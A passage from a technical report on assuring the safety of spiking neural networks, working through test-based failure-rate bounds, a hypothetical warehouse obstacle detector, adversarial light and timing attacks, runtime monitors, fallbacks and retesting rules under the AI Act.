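The paper derives one limit on weight drift, but it is too loose to be useful. It allows an average change of 0.004 times the maximum weight per second, enough for a weight to cross its whole range in about four minutes. Over five years, that adds up to 630,000 times the maximum weight, yet the learning rule already keeps each weight between zero and the maximum. The paper's formula and settings give 0.04 per second, ten times the stated figure, which would reduce the crossing time to 25 seconds.

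### How far testing can limit a failure rate

Suppose a device fails with probability p on each use. The probability that it passes n independent trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. The table uses the two processing times from the previous section, 1.25 milliseconds per input for the small network on Akida and 3.4 seconds per input for the SpikingNav encoder on Thruster-V2.

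| Failure rate to rule out | Trials without failure | Time at 1.25 ms | Time at 3.4 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 seconds | 2.8 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1 hour | 118 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 43 days | 323 years |

A single failure in n trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, so the tester would need about 4.7 million trials to support a rate of one in a million.

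Getting independent trials that resemble actual use is often harder than finding time to run them on the chip. Three million consecutive frames from a few aisles amount to far fewer than three million independent trials. The failure rate also needs a unit, such as failures per decision or per hour. A detector that makes ten decisions a second and fails on one in a million fails about once every 28 hours of driving. Showing that it fails at most once in a million hours would take three million hours without a failure, or 342 robots driving day and night for a year.

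The 3/n bound does not apply when an attacker chooses the input, because the attacker can use the same rare harmful change every time.

The bound can still help with attacks if the tester samples recordings instead of changes. Suppose the tester draws 300 recordings at random and proves by exhaustive search that no permitted change to any of them causes an error. The tester can then be 95 per cent confident that at most 1 per cent of recordings from the same source are vulnerable to a permitted change. If the tester uses an attack instead of an exhaustive search, the 1 per cent limit applies only to recordings on which that attack would succeed.

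### A worked case: an obstacle detector

A hypothetical warehouse robot has an event camera of 128 by 128 pixels. Its SNN receives a binary grid of ten time bins, each 10 milliseconds long, and outputs "obstacle" or "clear" ten times a second. The robot drives at up to 2 metres per second and needs one metre to brake. If the SNN can recognise people from three metres away, it has one second at top speed, or ten decisions, to trigger the brakes.

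#### Threat and budget

The developer first lists where an attacker could interfere. An attacker who can send data over the camera's cable could replay a recording of an empty aisle. No detector can withstand this, because the replayed input is a real recording for which "clear" is the correct answer. The assurance case must therefore rely on protecting the cable, not on the network's robustness.

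An attacker in the aisle could point a flickering light at the camera. If the light affects a 16-by-16-pixel patch, the attacker may be able to change 5,120 entries, which allows up to about 10¹⁵⁴¹ different inputs. An attacker who can tamper with the software that reads the camera could delay events.

Perturbation budgets for moved, added and deleted events already exist, but the developer has to measure how many events a given lamp changes on the system's camera.

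#### Frozen settings

The developer then fixes the weights, thresholds, leak factor, time window, bin width, rounding rule and preprocessing code, and switches off learning on the chip. This is ordinary configuration control and needs no new research.

Results for one setting do not carry over to a similar one, as figures from Gupta and colleagues show. For their single-pendulum controller, they calculated how far the output could exceed the safe range at each time window. Lengthening the window from 10 to 15 steps cut the mean squared error from 0.0070 to 0.0034 but raised the calculated excess from 0.042 to 0.104. Part of that increase may be due to solver timeouts, after which the method assumes the less favourable value. Rechecking can also be slow, as the whole procedure took 68 seconds at 10 steps and 72 minutes at 17.

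#### Attacks

The developer attacks the frozen network with several surrogates, long runs and a gradient-free search, and combines the results for each input. Changes from "obstacle" to "clear" count as dangerous. The reverse changes stop the robot needlessly and should be counted separately. Because the robot makes ten decisions during its approach, the developer should also search for a single light pattern that works on all ten.

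Existing methods can supply this evidence, but failed attacks would not prove the detector safe. Delays are likely to be the harder case, because the retiming attack by Yu and colleagues rarely failed on binary recordings, even when it could shift events by only one bin. Unless tests on this detector give a much better result, the developer has to keep attackers out of the camera software.

#### Certificates and exact checks

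None of the certificates described earlier is large enough to cover the flickering light. Exhaustive search can cover very small changes. If a recording has 20,000 occupied entries, moving one event by one bin can produce at most 40,000 different inputs. At the speed of the Akida network, checking them takes 50 seconds per recording, or about four hours for 300 recordings. Checking every addition or deletion of one event takes about seven minutes per recording, but checking every pair of such changes takes about two years. A larger network would take longer.

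The assurance case can therefore include an exact statement about single events. This covers an occasional sensor error but not a deliberate attack with a lamp.

#### Chip tests

The developer replays all the saved adversarial inputs on the chip and searches for new ones there. The methods exist, but the published results fall far short of what a safety claim would need. Kaczmarek tested the defended network on Akida with smaller attacks than those described earlier. PGD with half the usual perturbation budget still succeeded 5.1 per cent of the time, and random delays of up to 1 millisecond succeeded 8.7 per cent of the time. At 8.7 per cent, 300 trials would produce about 26 failures.

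#### Monitoring and fallback

A runtime monitor checks the event stream while the robot drives and stops the robot when something looks wrong. It can detect a sudden burst of events or a blinded region of the camera, but it can't detect delayed events if it only counts events.

False alarms limit how sensitive the monitor can be. At ten decisions a second, a monitor that raises a false alarm once in 10,000 decisions stops the robot about every 17 minutes. Again, it is easy to get the unit of the rate wrong. Kumar TP and Agnihotri propose a spiking monitor that samples 256 channels of satellite data every second. They give its false-alarm probability as 0.114 per hour, but 0.114 is the probability that at least one channel produces a false spike in a single sample. About 410 samples an hour would contain a false spike, although the network that processes the spikes may ignore many of them.

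As a fallback, the robot could carry a laser scanner that triggers the brakes through a separate circuit. Scanners and separate braking circuits are established technology, but the developer has to show that the light used to attack the event camera does not also disable the scanner.

### Can safeguards carry the claim?

Some engineers would base the whole claim on the scanner and the brakes, because the claim concerns collisions and a person is safe if the robot stops, whichever component detected them. This approach also covers attacks that nobody anticipated when choosing a perturbation budget. Article 15 permits fail-safe plans, and EASA's *CoDANN II*, a report written with the company Daedalean, considers runtime monitoring and conventional tracking around a neural network that detects air traffic.

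The usual calculation for safeguards assumes that failures are independent, but an attacker can make this assumption false. Suppose a robot's network misses one person in 100 and its scanner misses one in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both fail for one person in 100,000. If an attacker can make the network fail every time, only the scanner can detect people, and the system misses one person in 1,000. The same problem affects repeated decisions. If the network misses a person 10 per cent of the time and the misses are independent, the probability of ten in a row is one in 10 billion. But if an attacker's light causes a miss on all ten decisions, the robot drives on.

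The developer can therefore base the safety claim on the safeguards alone if they meet the safety target without the network. The network may then save time or make the robot brake more smoothly, and weak evidence of its robustness is acceptable. If meeting the target depends on the network detecting people that the scanner misses, the developer needs evidence of how the network performs in the worst case.

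A fallback that is always on also uses energy, which undermines the main reason for choosing an SNN. This matters most on small satellites, such as one Kumar TP and Agnihotri describe that has 2 watts for all its computing. They propose dividing tasks between a spiking processor and a conventional one, which could keep critical functions off the SNN. But they assign tasks by data sparsity and required response time, not by how dangerous a failure would be.

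### Testing again after a change

The evidence applies to one configuration, so the assurance case should state in advance which changes make it out of date. For the obstacle detector, the list could look like this:

| Change | Work to repeat |
|---|---|
| Weights, thresholds, leak factor, time window or bin width | All attacks, exact checks and chip tests |
| Chip, firmware or compiler | Comparison with the reference model spike by spike, and all chip tests if any spike differs |
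| Camera, lens or software that reads the events | Measurement of the budget, then all tests |
| Higher speed, new site or different lighting | The claim, the budget and tests on new recordings |
| Publication of a stronger attack | Attacks on the unchanged network |
| Learning during use | All tests, for every set of weights the robot is allowed to use |

Replaying old adversarial inputs is a quick first check after a network changes, but the tester also has to rerun the attacks from scratch on the new network. The developer may have trained the new network on the old inputs, and it may still fail on others.

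Radiation can change a deployed network without anyone modifying it. Kumar TP and Agnihotri assume that radiation in low orbit flips each memory bit with a probability of one in 100 million per day. In a memory of 4 million bits, that averages one flipped bit every 25 days, or about 73 in five years. Unless something corrects these errors, the satellite ends up running an untested network. A checksum can detect the change, and reloading the original weights restores the tested network, which doesn't need retesting.

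Under the July 2026 amendment, high-risk systems already on the market when the AI Act's requirements begin to apply need not meet them unless their design changes significantly, in which case all the relevant requirements apply. Special rules cover systems for public authorities. The explanatory recital gives no examples of a significant change, so it is unclear whether a new firing threshold or a longer time window would count.
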